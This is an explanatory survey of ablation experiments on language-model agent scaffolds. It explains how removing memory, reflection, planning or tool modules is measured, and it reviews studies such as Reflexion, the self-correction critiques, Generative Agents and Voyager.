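# Ablating memory, reflection, planning and tools in language-model agents

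## Agent scaffolds, their modules, and what an ablation measures

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing software or finding an answer on the web. The model only takes in text and produces more text. The rest of the agent, which consists of ordinary software and written instructions, is called the scaffold. The scaffold assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, keeps records and ends the run. Much of the 2026 literature calls the scaffold a "harness".

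The parts of a scaffold are called modules, and most designs include four: memory, reflection, planning and tools. An ablation is an experiment that removes, restricts or replaces one module, holds the rest of the agent fixed, and compares the two versions on the same tasks. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for removing parts of a neural network, but a scaffold ablation changes only the software and text around the network.

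### The agent loop

In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka describes an agent as a control loop around the model. On each turn, the scaffold sends the model a prompt, the model's output names an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result, called the observation, to the next prompt. The loop repeats until the output contains a final answer instead of an action, or the run hits a limit on steps, time or money.

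The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any information it needs on turn ten must be in the text the scaffold sends on that turn. That text must fit in the context window, the amount a model can take in at once. Most modules therefore work by adding text to the context window, and removing a module usually means leaving that text out.

Suppose a user types "fix the failing test" in a folder that holds a small program for handling dates. Raschka uses much the same request as an example and points out that it is not self-contained, since it lacks the command that runs the tests and the location of the code. The first prompt therefore contains much more than the request. It starts with general instructions, descriptions of the tools and a summary of the project, which are stable, so the scaffold can reuse them across turns. Short-term memory, the recent transcript and the user's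 latest message come next, and these change.

On turn one the model outputs a request to run the tests. A scaffold of the kind Raschka describes first checks whether the tool exists, the arguments are valid, the user must approve the action and any file path lies inside the project. It then runs the tests and appends the output. Forty tests pass, and one fails because the program accepts 30 February as a date. The model requests the file with the date code on turn two and an edit that limits February to 28 days on turn three. On turn four it requests another test run. The test that failed now passes, but a test for leap years fails. The model requests a corrected limit on turn five and another test run on turn six, and all the tests pass. On turn seven it outputs a short message to the user with no action in it, so the loop stops. The full record of these turns is the run's trajectory.

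### What the four modules add

The tools module puts descriptions of the available tools in every prompt and adds an observation after each call. Without tools, the date repair becomes a single exchange. The model can still propose a plausible fix, but it hasn't seen the file or the error message, and the user would have to run the commands and paste in the results.

Few experiments on coding agents go that far. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with an agent that already has a command line, and their tools module adds four dedicated tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files. Their ablation therefore measures what purpose-built tools add to a command line. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) switches the whole tool interface on and off in agents that answer factual questions and solve arithmetic problems, which measures what any tool access adds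 to a model without a command line. Although both experiments ablate "tools", their results are not directly comparable.

Raschka divides an agent's memory into the transcript, which records every request, output and observation, and working memory, a short summary of the current task, important files and recent notes. In a long run, the transcript outgrows the context window. The scaffold then clips long outputs, drops duplicate files and compresses old turns more than recent ones, but keeps working memory in the prompt. Some agents also have a long-term store that persists after the task ends, and the scaffold retrieves entries that look relevant.

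In a seven-turn repair, deleting the working notes would probably change little, because the same information is still in the transcript. Deleting the transcript as well would ruin the run, because the model would see the request as if for the first time on every turn and might ask for the same test run until it reached the step limit. Deleting a long-term store would matter only on the next task in the same project, when the agent would have to find the test command again.

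Planning adds a list of intermediate goals, usually before the first action. Liu's version is a standing instruction to break the task into sub-goals. Hu and colleagues built a tool with which the model writes a to-do list of at most ten items and marks no more than one as in progress. The scaffold checks the list's format, adds the current version to the prompt and inserts a reminder when several rounds pass without an update. For the date program, the list might be to run the tests, find the function, correct it and run all the tests again. Without a list, the model chooses each action from the transcript alone. It may well take the same steps in the same order, but the last step is the easiest to skip, and skipping it would leave the leap-year error in place.

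Reflection adds the model's written assessment of its own work. Liu appends a self-evaluation prompt after every step; other scaffolds wait until a whole attempt has failed and carry the critique into the next one. In the date example, the reflection would be a remark between turns four and five that a fixed limit of 28 days ignores leap years. Deleting the module removes this remark and the prompt for it. The model still receives the failed test result through the tools, and it may write the same diagnosis unprompted at the start of its next output. This is especially likely with reasoning models, which, as Raschka explains, spend extra computation on intermediate reasoning and on checking it. The ablation therefore removes the scaffold's request for reflection but not the model's ability to reflect.

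Hu and colleagues divide the agent differently, into twelve modules, and treat five as the core: tools, planning, context and memory, subagents, and skills. Subagents take over part of a task, and skills are written procedures for recurring work. In Hu and colleagues' experimental agent, each subagent starts with a fresh history, and the scaffold loads a skill's text only when the model calls for it.

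*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues, offers a more theoretical scheme that describes an agent by its memory, its actions and its decision procedure. Memory is divided into a working memory for the current step and long-term stores for past events, facts and skills. Actions are either external, such as a tool call, or internal: retrieving from memory, reasoning, and writing to long-term memory. The decision procedure is a repeated cycle in which the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. In this scheme, tools are external actions and planning is part of the decision procedure. Reflection is reasoning whose result the agent may store, rather than a separate part of the agent. If an agent stores its critiques in long-term memory, deleting that memory also disables reflection. Liu cites this framework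 for the five components of that study, which are the four modules above and a separate instruction to reason step by step.

### Forms of ablation

The simplest ablation deletes the module, which also shortens the prompt, often reduces the number of model calls, and makes the run cost less. A difference in score can come from any of these changes as well as from the missing content. Liu ran a control with length-matched prompts to address the change in prompt length.

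Restriction keeps the module but limits it. An experimenter might remove the agent's file editor but leave its command line, keep only the last three notes in memory, or allow one round of reflection instead of five. Such experiments can show how much of a module the agent needs, which deletion cannot.

A substitution ablation replaces a module with a weaker or simpler version. For example, random notes can replace relevant ones, a generic plan can replace the model's own, and the words "try again" can replace a diagnosis. If the substitute is about as long as the original and appears at the same point in the run, the comparison separates the effect of the content's quality from the effect of extra text or an extra attempt. Substitution is also the practical choice when removing a part would stop the agent from running and leave nothing to score, as with the code that reads actions from the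 model's output.

The experimenter can also start with a bare agent and add modules. Hu and colleagues did this with NanoHarness, which combines a minimal command-line agent called mini-SWE-agent with modules that can be enabled one at a time or together. Liu used a factorial design, running all 2^5 = 32 on/off combinations of five modules. These combinations include both the deletions from the full agent and the additions to the bare one.

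### Where the method came from

The word "ablation" and the idea both come from physiology. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of living animals and recorded which abilities they lost. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had been almost unable to speak and found damage from disease in the left frontal lobe. Neurologists have long disputed how far a lost ability shows where a function is located. The section "What a lost ability says about how the agent works" discusses the same question for agents.

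AI researchers adopted the method in the 1970s, in work on programs that understand speech. Like today's agents, these programs had modules. *The Hearsay Speech Understanding System* (Reddy, Erman and colleagues, 1973) describes a system with separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, which communicated through a shared database called a blackboard. Researchers usually credit the term "ablation" to a tutorial on speech-understanding systems that Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, gave at a 1974 symposium. *Speech Recognition* (Reddy, 1975) contains the papers from that meeting. Newell wanted to use the method because engineers who design each component still do not know how much it contributes to the performance of the whole. He added that the method requires graceful degradation, meaning that the system must keep working, even if less well, when a part is missing.

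Similar experiments soon followed. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) varied four design choices in a speech understanding program, including whether to process a sentence from left to right or outward from the most reliable words. Each choice had two options, and Paxton used a factorial design, testing all sixteen combinations on 60 simulated utterances.

Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, noted that researchers could remove knowledge sources from Hearsay-II, the successor system, to test their effectiveness. But a designer faced ten to fifteen decisions with three to ten options each, which he estimated gave between a million and a hundred million possible systems. Because the choices interacted, nobody could judge a single choice outside a complete system.

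### Two effects for one module

Some notation makes Reddy's difficulty exact. Let N be the full set of modules, and let v(S) be the score of an agent that has only the modules in the set S. Then v(N) is the score of the full agent and v(empty) the score of the bare one. For a module i there are two natural measures:

- Leave-one-out effect: v(N) - v(N without i)
- Add-one-in effect: v(i) - v(empty)

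Removing a module from the full agent measures its leave-one-out effect, and adding it to the bare agent measures its add-one-in effect. The two can differ because a module's effect can depend on which other modules are present. Suppose an agent with two optional modules, reflection and tools, is tested on 100 tasks. The bare agent solves 10 tasks, the agent with reflection alone also solves 10, the agent with tools alone solves 40, and the agent with both solves 50. The add-one-in effect of reflection is 10 - 10 = 0, since the model has little to reflect on without the test results that tools provide. Its leave-one-out effect is 50 - 40 = 10.

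Redundant modules produce the opposite pattern. Suppose working notes and a to-do list both remind the model to rerun the tests, and the agent solves 40 tasks with neither module and 50 with either or both. Each module then has an add-one-in effect of 10 and a leave-one-out effect of zero. Someone who only removed one module at a time would conclude that neither did anything, even though removing both reduces the number of solved tasks by ten.

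With two modules, a module's leave-one-out effect minus its add-one-in effect equals the interaction between the two modules, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For reflection and tools, the joint effect is 40 and the separate effects are 0 and 30, so the interaction is +10. For the notes and the list, the joint effect is 10 and the separate effects sum to 20, so the interaction is -10. With more modules, there are many partial combinations between the bare agent and the full one. The Shapley value averages a module's contribution over all the orders in which the modules could be added (see "When modules interact: factorial designs and Shapley values").

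The bare agent also varies from study to study. Hu and colleagues start with an agent that can already run any shell command, while Liu starts with a model that has no tools and gets up to four reasoning steps. Equal add-one-in effects in the two studies would therefore not mean that the added modules were equally helpful.

### The tasks behind the scores

The value of v also depends on the benchmark, the fixed set of tasks on which the experimenter runs every version of the agent. Six benchmarks recur in the literature on agent ablations:

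- HumanEval tests the writing of short Python functions from a description, with unit tests to check the answers.
- HotpotQA tests "multi-hop" question answering, in which the answer depends on facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- ALFWorld tests household chores in a simulated home that the agent perceives and acts on through text, such as cleaning a mug and putting it away.
- SWE-bench Verified tests the repair of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which human reviewers screened for fairness.
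- Terminal-Bench tests work at a command line, such as compiling software or configuring a server.
- GAIA tests general assistance through questions with short, checkable answers that may require web search, file reading and several steps of reasoning.

An ablation can measure a module's benefit only on tasks that use the module. Compressing old transcripts is no help on a HumanEval problem, which fits easily into one prompt, but it could help on a long SWE-bench Verified repair, where file contents and test logs may fill the context window.

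Researchers use these results for two main purposes. The first is to explain which part of the scaffold produces a given success or failure, and how. For this, they want comparisons in which only one thing changes. The second is to estimate capability. A safety evaluator testing a model for a dangerous skill needs to know how well it could perform with a good scaffold. The evaluator therefore looks for the strongest combination of modules that reasonable effort can find, even if no one can explain why it works. Bringing out this performance is called elicitation.

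## Reflection: what Reflexion's ablations show

Much of the later work on reflection responds to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that an agent could learn from a failed attempt, without any change to the model, by carrying a written critique into the next attempt. Most of the experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are out of date. The ablations are still useful because reflection usually comes with a second attempt and a signal that the first one failed, and Shinn and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the three.

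### The Reflexion loop

Reflexion has three components. The actor attempts the task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and the self-reflection model writes a lesson from it. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models with different prompts, while the evaluator can be a language model or ordinary code. A run goes as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task with any stored lessons in its prompt.
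2. The evaluator scores the trajectory. If the attempt passes, the loop ends.
3. If the attempt fails, the self-reflection model receives the trajectory, the score and the earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson in plain language.
4. The scaffold stores the lesson, resets the task and returns to the first step.

The memory holds only one lesson for the programming agent and three for the ALFWorld and HotpotQA agents, so that the prompt fits in the context window.

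In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first attempt, it picked up the mug from a desk that also held the lamp, walked to another desk and twice tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its lesson, the agent wrote that the lamp was on the first desk and proposed going there first. It followed this plan on the second attempt and succeeded.

The evaluator differed by task. For HotpotQA, it compared the agent's answer with the benchmark's reference answer. For ALFWorld, a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests and the scaffold ran them. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, has a comparable self-verification step (see "Memory: removing stored experience from Generative Agents and Voyager").

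### Removing the tests or the reflection

The main ablation used GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated from Python into Rust. The score is the share of problems for which the submitted program passes the benchmark's own tests.

| Version | Self-written tests | Written reflection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | no | no | 0.60 |
| Reflection only | no | yes | 0.52 |
| Tests only | yes | no | 0.60 |
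| Reflexion | yes | yes | 0.68 |

Reflection without tests did worse than no reflection. Shinn and colleagues explain that without tests the agent could not tell whether its program was already correct, so it had to go through every round of revision and damaged programs that had worked.

This explanation is plausible, but the ablation changed two things at once. Removing the tests took away both the error reports that the reflection would have used and the rule for stopping early. Either loss could have lowered the score. Two more versions would separate these effects. In one, the tests would decide when to stop, but the self-reflection model would not receive their results. In the other, it would receive the results, but the agent would have to complete every round. Shinn and colleagues ran neither, so the 0.52 does not show that reflection without test results is harmful in itself.

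In the version with tests only, the agent saw which tests had failed and tried again without first writing an explanation. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but the revised programs did not fix them, and the score stayed at 0.60. Shinn and colleagues conclude that trial and error without reflection is ineffective for complex programs. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model and 50 problems, where each problem counts for 0.02 of the score (see "Sample size, budgets and other conditions of a fair ablation"). The two modules appear to have helped only in combination, and "When modules interact: factorial designs and Shapley values" covers how to divide the credit between them.

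### Retrying without a written lesson

A second attempt can succeed by luck, or because the prompt contains a record of the first. Shinn and colleagues controlled for each possibility on a different benchmark.

The Reflexion paper tested an agent on 100 HotpotQA questions, giving it the relevant Wikipedia passages so that it only had to reason and not search. The agent answered 39% of the questions wrongly at first, and Reflexion raised its accuracy by 14 percentage points. Reflexion, which has the agent write a lesson from its last attempt, scored 8 points higher than an agent whose prompt included a plain record of that attempt, so the lesson step helped beyond the record itself. But writing the lesson required an extra model call, and the paper did not test a substitute such as generic advice of the same length. The 8 points therefore measure the whole reflection step, including any benefit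 from extra computation or simple encouragement.

The ALFWorld control tested retrying alone. Whenever the rule flagged a failed attempt, the scaffold reset the simulated home and the agent tried again without a reflection on the failure. Over twelve rounds, the agent with reflection solved 130 of 134 tasks. The control stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds and finished about 22 percentage points lower. In many of its failures, the model acted as if it were holding an object when it wasn't, then based a long series of actions on that mistake. Reflection eliminated nearly all such cases.

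Both ALFWorld agents could retry equally often, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. But the control started each attempt with no information about the previous one. In the desk-lamp example, the decisive fact was the lamp's location, which a plain record of the attempt would also have contained. The ALFWorld result therefore shows that carrying over information from a failed attempt helps, but only the HotpotQA comparison provides evidence on whether that information should be a written lesson.

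### Where Reflexion did not help

On HumanEval in Python, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1 to 91.0. On MBPP, another benchmark of short Python problems, the score fell from 80.1 to 77.1. Shinn and colleagues trace the difference to the tests the agent writes for itself. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the loop ends and the agent submits it.

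False passes explain why Reflexion gained so little, but they cannot by themselves bring the score below the base model's. If a wrong first program passes its tests, the base model would have failed that problem too. Apart from chance differences between runs, a net loss requires the loop to turn correct programs into wrong ones. The published figures suggest this happened because the agent often tried to repair working code. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed the agent's own tests were correct, against 40% on HumanEval. On the Rust version of MBPP, false passes were equally common, but a smaller share of the failing programs were correct (51%), and Reflexion raised the score from 70.9 to 75.4.

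Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four rounds on 100 requests because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not useful. They suggest the task requires more varied exploration than the agent could produce. In ALFWorld the agent can see from its observations which actions are possible, whereas a shop's search engine may return the wrong products for an ambiguous query and give no hint of a better one.

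Reflexion's benefit also depended on the strength of the model. Starchat-beta, a much weaker open model, averaged 0.26 on HumanEval over eight runs, both with and without Reflexion.

### Outside feedback and self-judgement

The most influential objection to these results is that the HotpotQA evaluator used the reference answers, so the agent learned after each attempt whether it had been right. An agent answering a real question doesn't have this information.

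In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much reflection depends on checking answers against the reference. They used the same 100 HotpotQA questions and prompt, but without the Wikipedia passages, and added GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge). The loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the reference in one condition, while in the other the model decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with two rounds of revision in the last column.

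| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revision with reference answers | Revision without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |

Every gain became a loss. A simple formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows why. Let A be the share of first answers that are correct, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of correct answers that revision spoils. The change in accuracy is then

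(1 - A) × R - A × H

When the loop stops at the first correct answer, H is zero by design, and revision can only help. Without the reference answers, the second term applies again, and it matters most for models that are usually right. Zhang reports two cases, both with a repair rate of 35%. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on GSM8K and gained 25.5 points, even though revision spoiled 19% of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and lost 1.1 points, even though revision spoiled only 5% of its correct answers.

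The objection limits what Reflexion's HotpotQA result means, but the ablation is still informative. The agent with a plain record of its last attempt appears to have received the same verdicts as the agent with reflection, so the verdicts cannot account for the 8-point difference. The result shows that a written lesson helps an agent that already knows it has failed. The objection does not apply to the Rust experiment, in which the agent saw no reference solutions. The model wrote the tests itself, but running them gave it new information. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend using such outside feedback where it is available.

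Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in the evaluation of Self-Refine, another 2023 method in which a model critiques and revises its own output. One task was to write a passage containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt clearly asked for all of them. When the researchers put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, more than the 67.0% originally reported after self-correction. Self-correcting these drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. Anyone who ablated the reflection step with the original prompts would therefore have attributed to reflection a gain that came from the clearer instruction.

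An agent that receives a reliable verdict must still work out what went wrong. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied this step with a substitution ablation in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* Their models wrote programs, received the results of the benchmark's real tests, explained each failure and attempted a repair. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time when it used its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when human programmers explained the same failures. The experimenters judged 32 of 80 GPT-4 explanations clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 from the programmers. Weaker models also repaired more programs when a stronger model wrote the explanations.

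Olausson and colleagues also tested whether repairing programs works better than generating the same number of fresh ones. For GPT-4 on a benchmark of harder problems, ten first drafts with one repair each did 5% better than fresh programs alone, while two drafts with ten repairs each did 3% worse. Repair works best when at least one draft is close to correct, and a varied set of drafts makes that more likely.

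### Reflection in newer models

The claim that models cannot correct their reasoning without outside help no longer holds in general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models revise their answers without feedback. The largest gains came on SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision made correct answers wrong in at most 2.1% of all cases on SAT, compared with up to 13% on benchmarks of general reasoning and expert knowledge. Gemini gained only one or two points on those benchmarks. Stav and colleagues did not test whether answering again from scratch would have worked as well as revision.

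Revision can do harm even when answers are easy to check, and on other tasks it often does. In Zhang's study of 29 open-weight models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. All five revision instructions that Zhang compared on BoolQ reduced average accuracy. A neutral one reduced it least, and those that pushed the model to change its answer corrected fewer answers than they spoiled.

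Reasoning models check their work unprompted, and *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. The study covered eight such models' written reasoning on maths problems and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. Over 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On open-ended tasks, *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports that reflection raised pass rates but that models repeated the same kind of failure 85% of the time. It also reports that reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models.

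If models already reflect unprompted, an instruction to do so should add little. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) supports this with a test of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold. The agent had to set up 110 fluid simulations, and it succeeded on 106 both with and without an instruction to review its files before running the simulation. However, the instruction could have gained at most four more cases. It also came before any run had failed, so the experiment did not test lessons written after a failure, which Reflexion uses.

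By contrast, access to the results of actual runs mattered a great deal. The agent succeeded on 71.8% of the cases with at most two calls to the simulation software, and on 96.4% with up to ten. Shi and Zhang attribute the increase to repair from error messages. But repair can't explain all of it, because the more complex cases need more than two calls even when nothing goes wrong.

Agents still have trouble judging whether their own work is correct. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a series of requests to extend the same software feature. The agents could write and run their own tests but never saw the benchmark's hidden ones. An agent's code met the new requirements in 52.7% of cases when its last test passed, and in 45.2% when that test failed. A passing test was therefore almost useless as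 evidence that the code was correct. Reflexion had a milder form of this problem on MBPP, where the programming tasks were much smaller.

After a failed stage, the agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They repaired it in 34 of the 50 cases where they detected it. This fits Huang and colleagues' 2023 explanation that the main difficulty is judging whether an answer is correct. But Wang and colleagues did not add or remove a reflection module, so their results cannot show whether a written lesson would have helped.

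### Training a model to reflect

Another approach is to train the model on examples of successful recovery. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers built 557 simulated environments in which tools sometimes returned errors, and had nine models attempt tasks in them. They compared successful and failed runs of the same task to extract 1,170 rules for recovering from mistakes.

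These rules helped generate three kinds of training example: recovering in the middle of a failed run, starting again with a better plan, and responding to a user's correction. The experimenters kept only examples that ended in success and deleted the rules from the text so the model would learn to recover without them. A second stage used reinforcement learning to reward successful runs in environments with and without errors.

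Across five tool-use benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.2. Adding Reflexion's prompted reflection raised its average to 44.7, while the trained model averaged 58.6. Prompted reflection improved scores on four of the benchmarks but lowered the score on VitaBench, which simulates services such as food delivery and travel booking, from 11.4 to 6.8. The trained model scored 17.5 on VitaBench.

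The 13.9-point gap between prompted and trained reflection overstates what the reflective examples contributed, because the training also gave the model practice with tools. Agent-World is a fairer comparison because it trains the same base model in many environments without specifically teaching reflection. It averaged 53.6, which is 5 points below the model trained to reflect, and even that gap may partly come from other differences in training.

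Dong and colleagues also ran ablations on a benchmark that adds errors to tool results and user messages. Removing the examples of mid-run recovery lowered the score on one half of the benchmark from 45.9 to 41.3, the largest drop for any component. The score fell to 42.4 without the examples of a fresh start and to 43.0 without the user corrections.

*First Try Matters* suggests that training on reflection may help mainly by making a model's first answer more accurate. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on maths solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points, and later corrections for only 0.3. Reflection learned this way is also part of the model's weights, so an experimenter cannot remove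 it by deleting a module from the scaffold.

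## Memory: removing stored experience from Generative Agents and Voyager

Reflexion's agents kept at most three lessons, so the scaffold could put the whole memory into every prompt. When an agent has thousands of records, its memory module writes them to a store, retrieves only those that look relevant to the current step, and inserts their text into the prompt. Many modules also write summaries of older records. An experimenter can ablate any of these operations, so an agent "without memory" may have no records, or it may have every record and lack only the summaries.

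The two best-known memory ablations date from 2023. Generative Agents stores sentences about events, and Voyager stores programs.

### The memory stream in Generative Agents

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town of 25 characters, each controlled by GPT-3.5. Every character has a memory stream, which is a list of short sentences with the time of writing and of last retrieval. Most are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". When a character has to act or speak, the scaffold scores every memory:

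score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the scaffold last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the scaffold writes the memory. Cleaning a room gets a 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8.
- Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current situation. The scaffold calculates it from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

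The scaffold rescales each of the three values to run from 0 to 1 across the whole stream, then adds them. It inserts the highest-scoring memories that fit in the context window.

Suppose a student is talking to a classmate about a chemistry test, and the stream contains memories of this morning's breakfast and yesterday's chemistry lecture. Breakfast might get 1.0 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.2. The lecture might get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, a total of 1.7, so it ranks higher although it is older. Rescaling gives recency more weight than the slow decay alone would. A memory that the scaffold has not retrieved for two days still has a raw value of 0.79, but if it is the least recently retrieved in the stream, its rescaled value is 0.

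Reflections and plans go into the same stream. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day, the scaffold shows the model the 100 latest records and prompts it for high-level questions that can be answered from them. The scaffold retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes insights that cite the supporting records, such as that the character Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. Reflection here means summarising experience rather than diagnosing a failure, as it does in Reflexion. For planning, the model drafts the day in five to eight parts, then splits these into hours and then into blocks of 5 to 15 minutes.

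Because all three are records in one stream, an experimenter can ablate reflection or planning by hiding one type of record.

### The interview study

After two days of game time, Park and colleagues asked each agent 25 questions about self-knowledge, memory of people and events, plans, reactions to surprises, and judgements that require reflection. Four versions of each agent answered, each with access to different parts of the memory stream. A crowdworker who had watched a replay of the agent's life wrote a fifth set of answers.

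Each of 100 evaluators watched one character's replay and ranked the five answers to one question of each type from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games.

| Condition | Observations | Plans | Reflections | TrueSkill mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | yes | yes | yes | 29.89 |
| No reflection | yes | yes | no | 26.88 |
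| No reflection or planning | yes | no | no | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | – | – | – | 22.95 |
| No memory, planning or reflection | no | no | no | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agent with no access to the memory stream. The five means average about 25, which suggests that the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings. If so, evaluators would prefer the full agent to the one without reflection in about 69% of comparisons, and to the one with no access to the memory stream in about 93%.

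Park and colleagues also report that the full agent beat the fully ablated one by eight standard deviations. In TrueSkill, a standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as more rankings come in, so the figure reflects confidence in the difference more than its size.

The conditions remove components one after another, so the order affects what each step measures. Removing reflection first lowered the score by 3.01 points, which is a leave-one-out effect because the agent kept everything else. Removing planning next lowered it by another 1.24 points, but that agent had already lost its reflections. Removing observations last lowered it by 4.43 points, which is their add-one-in effect, the gain from giving observations to an agent that has none of the three. Without a condition that hides only the plans, nobody can tell whether planning matters less than reflection or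 whether the two partly depend on each other.

Without reflections, the character Maria said she did not know what her acquaintance Wolfgang would like for his birthday, despite many conversations with him. With them, she suggested something related to composing music with mathematics. Without observations, another character denied knowing a man she had met. The full agent also made mistakes, mostly in retrieval. One character knew what he planned to discuss at a Valentine's Day party but was unsure whether there was a party, because the scaffold had retrieved his plan but not the memory of hearing about the party.

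### Cutting access at the interview or throughout the run

Park and colleagues applied the ablations only during the interview. They ran one simulation with the full architecture, then hid some of the resulting memories from the ablated versions. The agent "without reflection" had therefore spent two days acting and talking with the help of its reflections, and its observations included conversations that those reflections had influenced.

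This ablation is applied at read-out, so it measures how much a type of record contributes to answers about a simulation that has already run. An ablation throughout the run would start the simulation without the module and measure how the agent behaves. The two can give very different results. According to Park and colleagues, a model that chooses Klaus's next action without a plan sends him to lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. An interview cannot detect this failure, because the full agent, which had a plan, produced the history behind every answer.

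The researchers chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged. A character without memory might never have heard of the party, for example, so a question about it would test different things in different conditions. Even a single simulation took several days and cost thousands of dollars.

They expect the measured differences to be underestimates, since an agent that had lacked a module from the start would have fallen further behind. This is plausible, but the design could also exaggerate some effects, because the evaluators compared each answer with a replay of the full agent's life. When the interviewer asked what a character would be doing at 10 am the next day, the agent could contradict a plan that it had made but that the scaffold had hidden. An agent that had never made plans would have had none to contradict.

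In a second evaluation, the researchers examined what happened in the town over the two days. One character started out intending to hold the party, and by the end 13 of the 25 characters knew about it. Five of the 12 who had heard about it from others attended. The researchers ran this test only with the full architecture, so it cannot show which kind of memory helped the news spread.

### Voyager's library of skills

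Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, describe an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Voyager controls its character by writing programs, and its memory is a library of programs that worked. It repeats this cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes the next task from the character's possessions, its surroundings, and its earlier successes and failures. This step is called the automatic curriculum.
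2. The scaffold retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library and inserts their code into the prompt.
3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The scaffold runs it and returns any coding errors along with feedback from the game, such as a message that the character needs seven more iron ingots.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. This is self-verification. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
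5. If the task is complete, the scaffold adds the program to the library, indexed by an embedding of a short description.

GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for the new task, and the scaffold then searches the library for programs whose descriptions match this suggestion and the feedback from the game. In 309 test searches, the top five results included the right skill 96.5% of the time, so failed retrieval should rarely limit the library's usefulness.

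New programs in Voyager's skill library can call old ones, which lets the agent build complicated skills from simple ones. Deleting the library should slow the agent down more than it disables it, because GPT-4 still has the basic commands for mining, crafting and fighting, and it can write a lost program again.

### The six ablations of Voyager

Wang and colleagues changed six parts of the agent and counted how many different items each version found. The full agent found 63 in 160 prompting iterations.

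| Part | Change | Items found |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic curriculum | Random choice among 101 items, or a fixed list of ten steps | 93% fewer with random tasks; also fewer with the fixed list |
| Skill library | Removal | Progress levels off late in the run |
| Game feedback | Removal from the coding prompt | Fewer |
| Coding errors | Removal from the coding prompt | Fewer |
| Self-verification | Removal, with four rounds of coding for every task | 73% fewer |
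| GPT-4 as programmer | Replacement by GPT-3.5 | Full agent finds 5.7 times as many |

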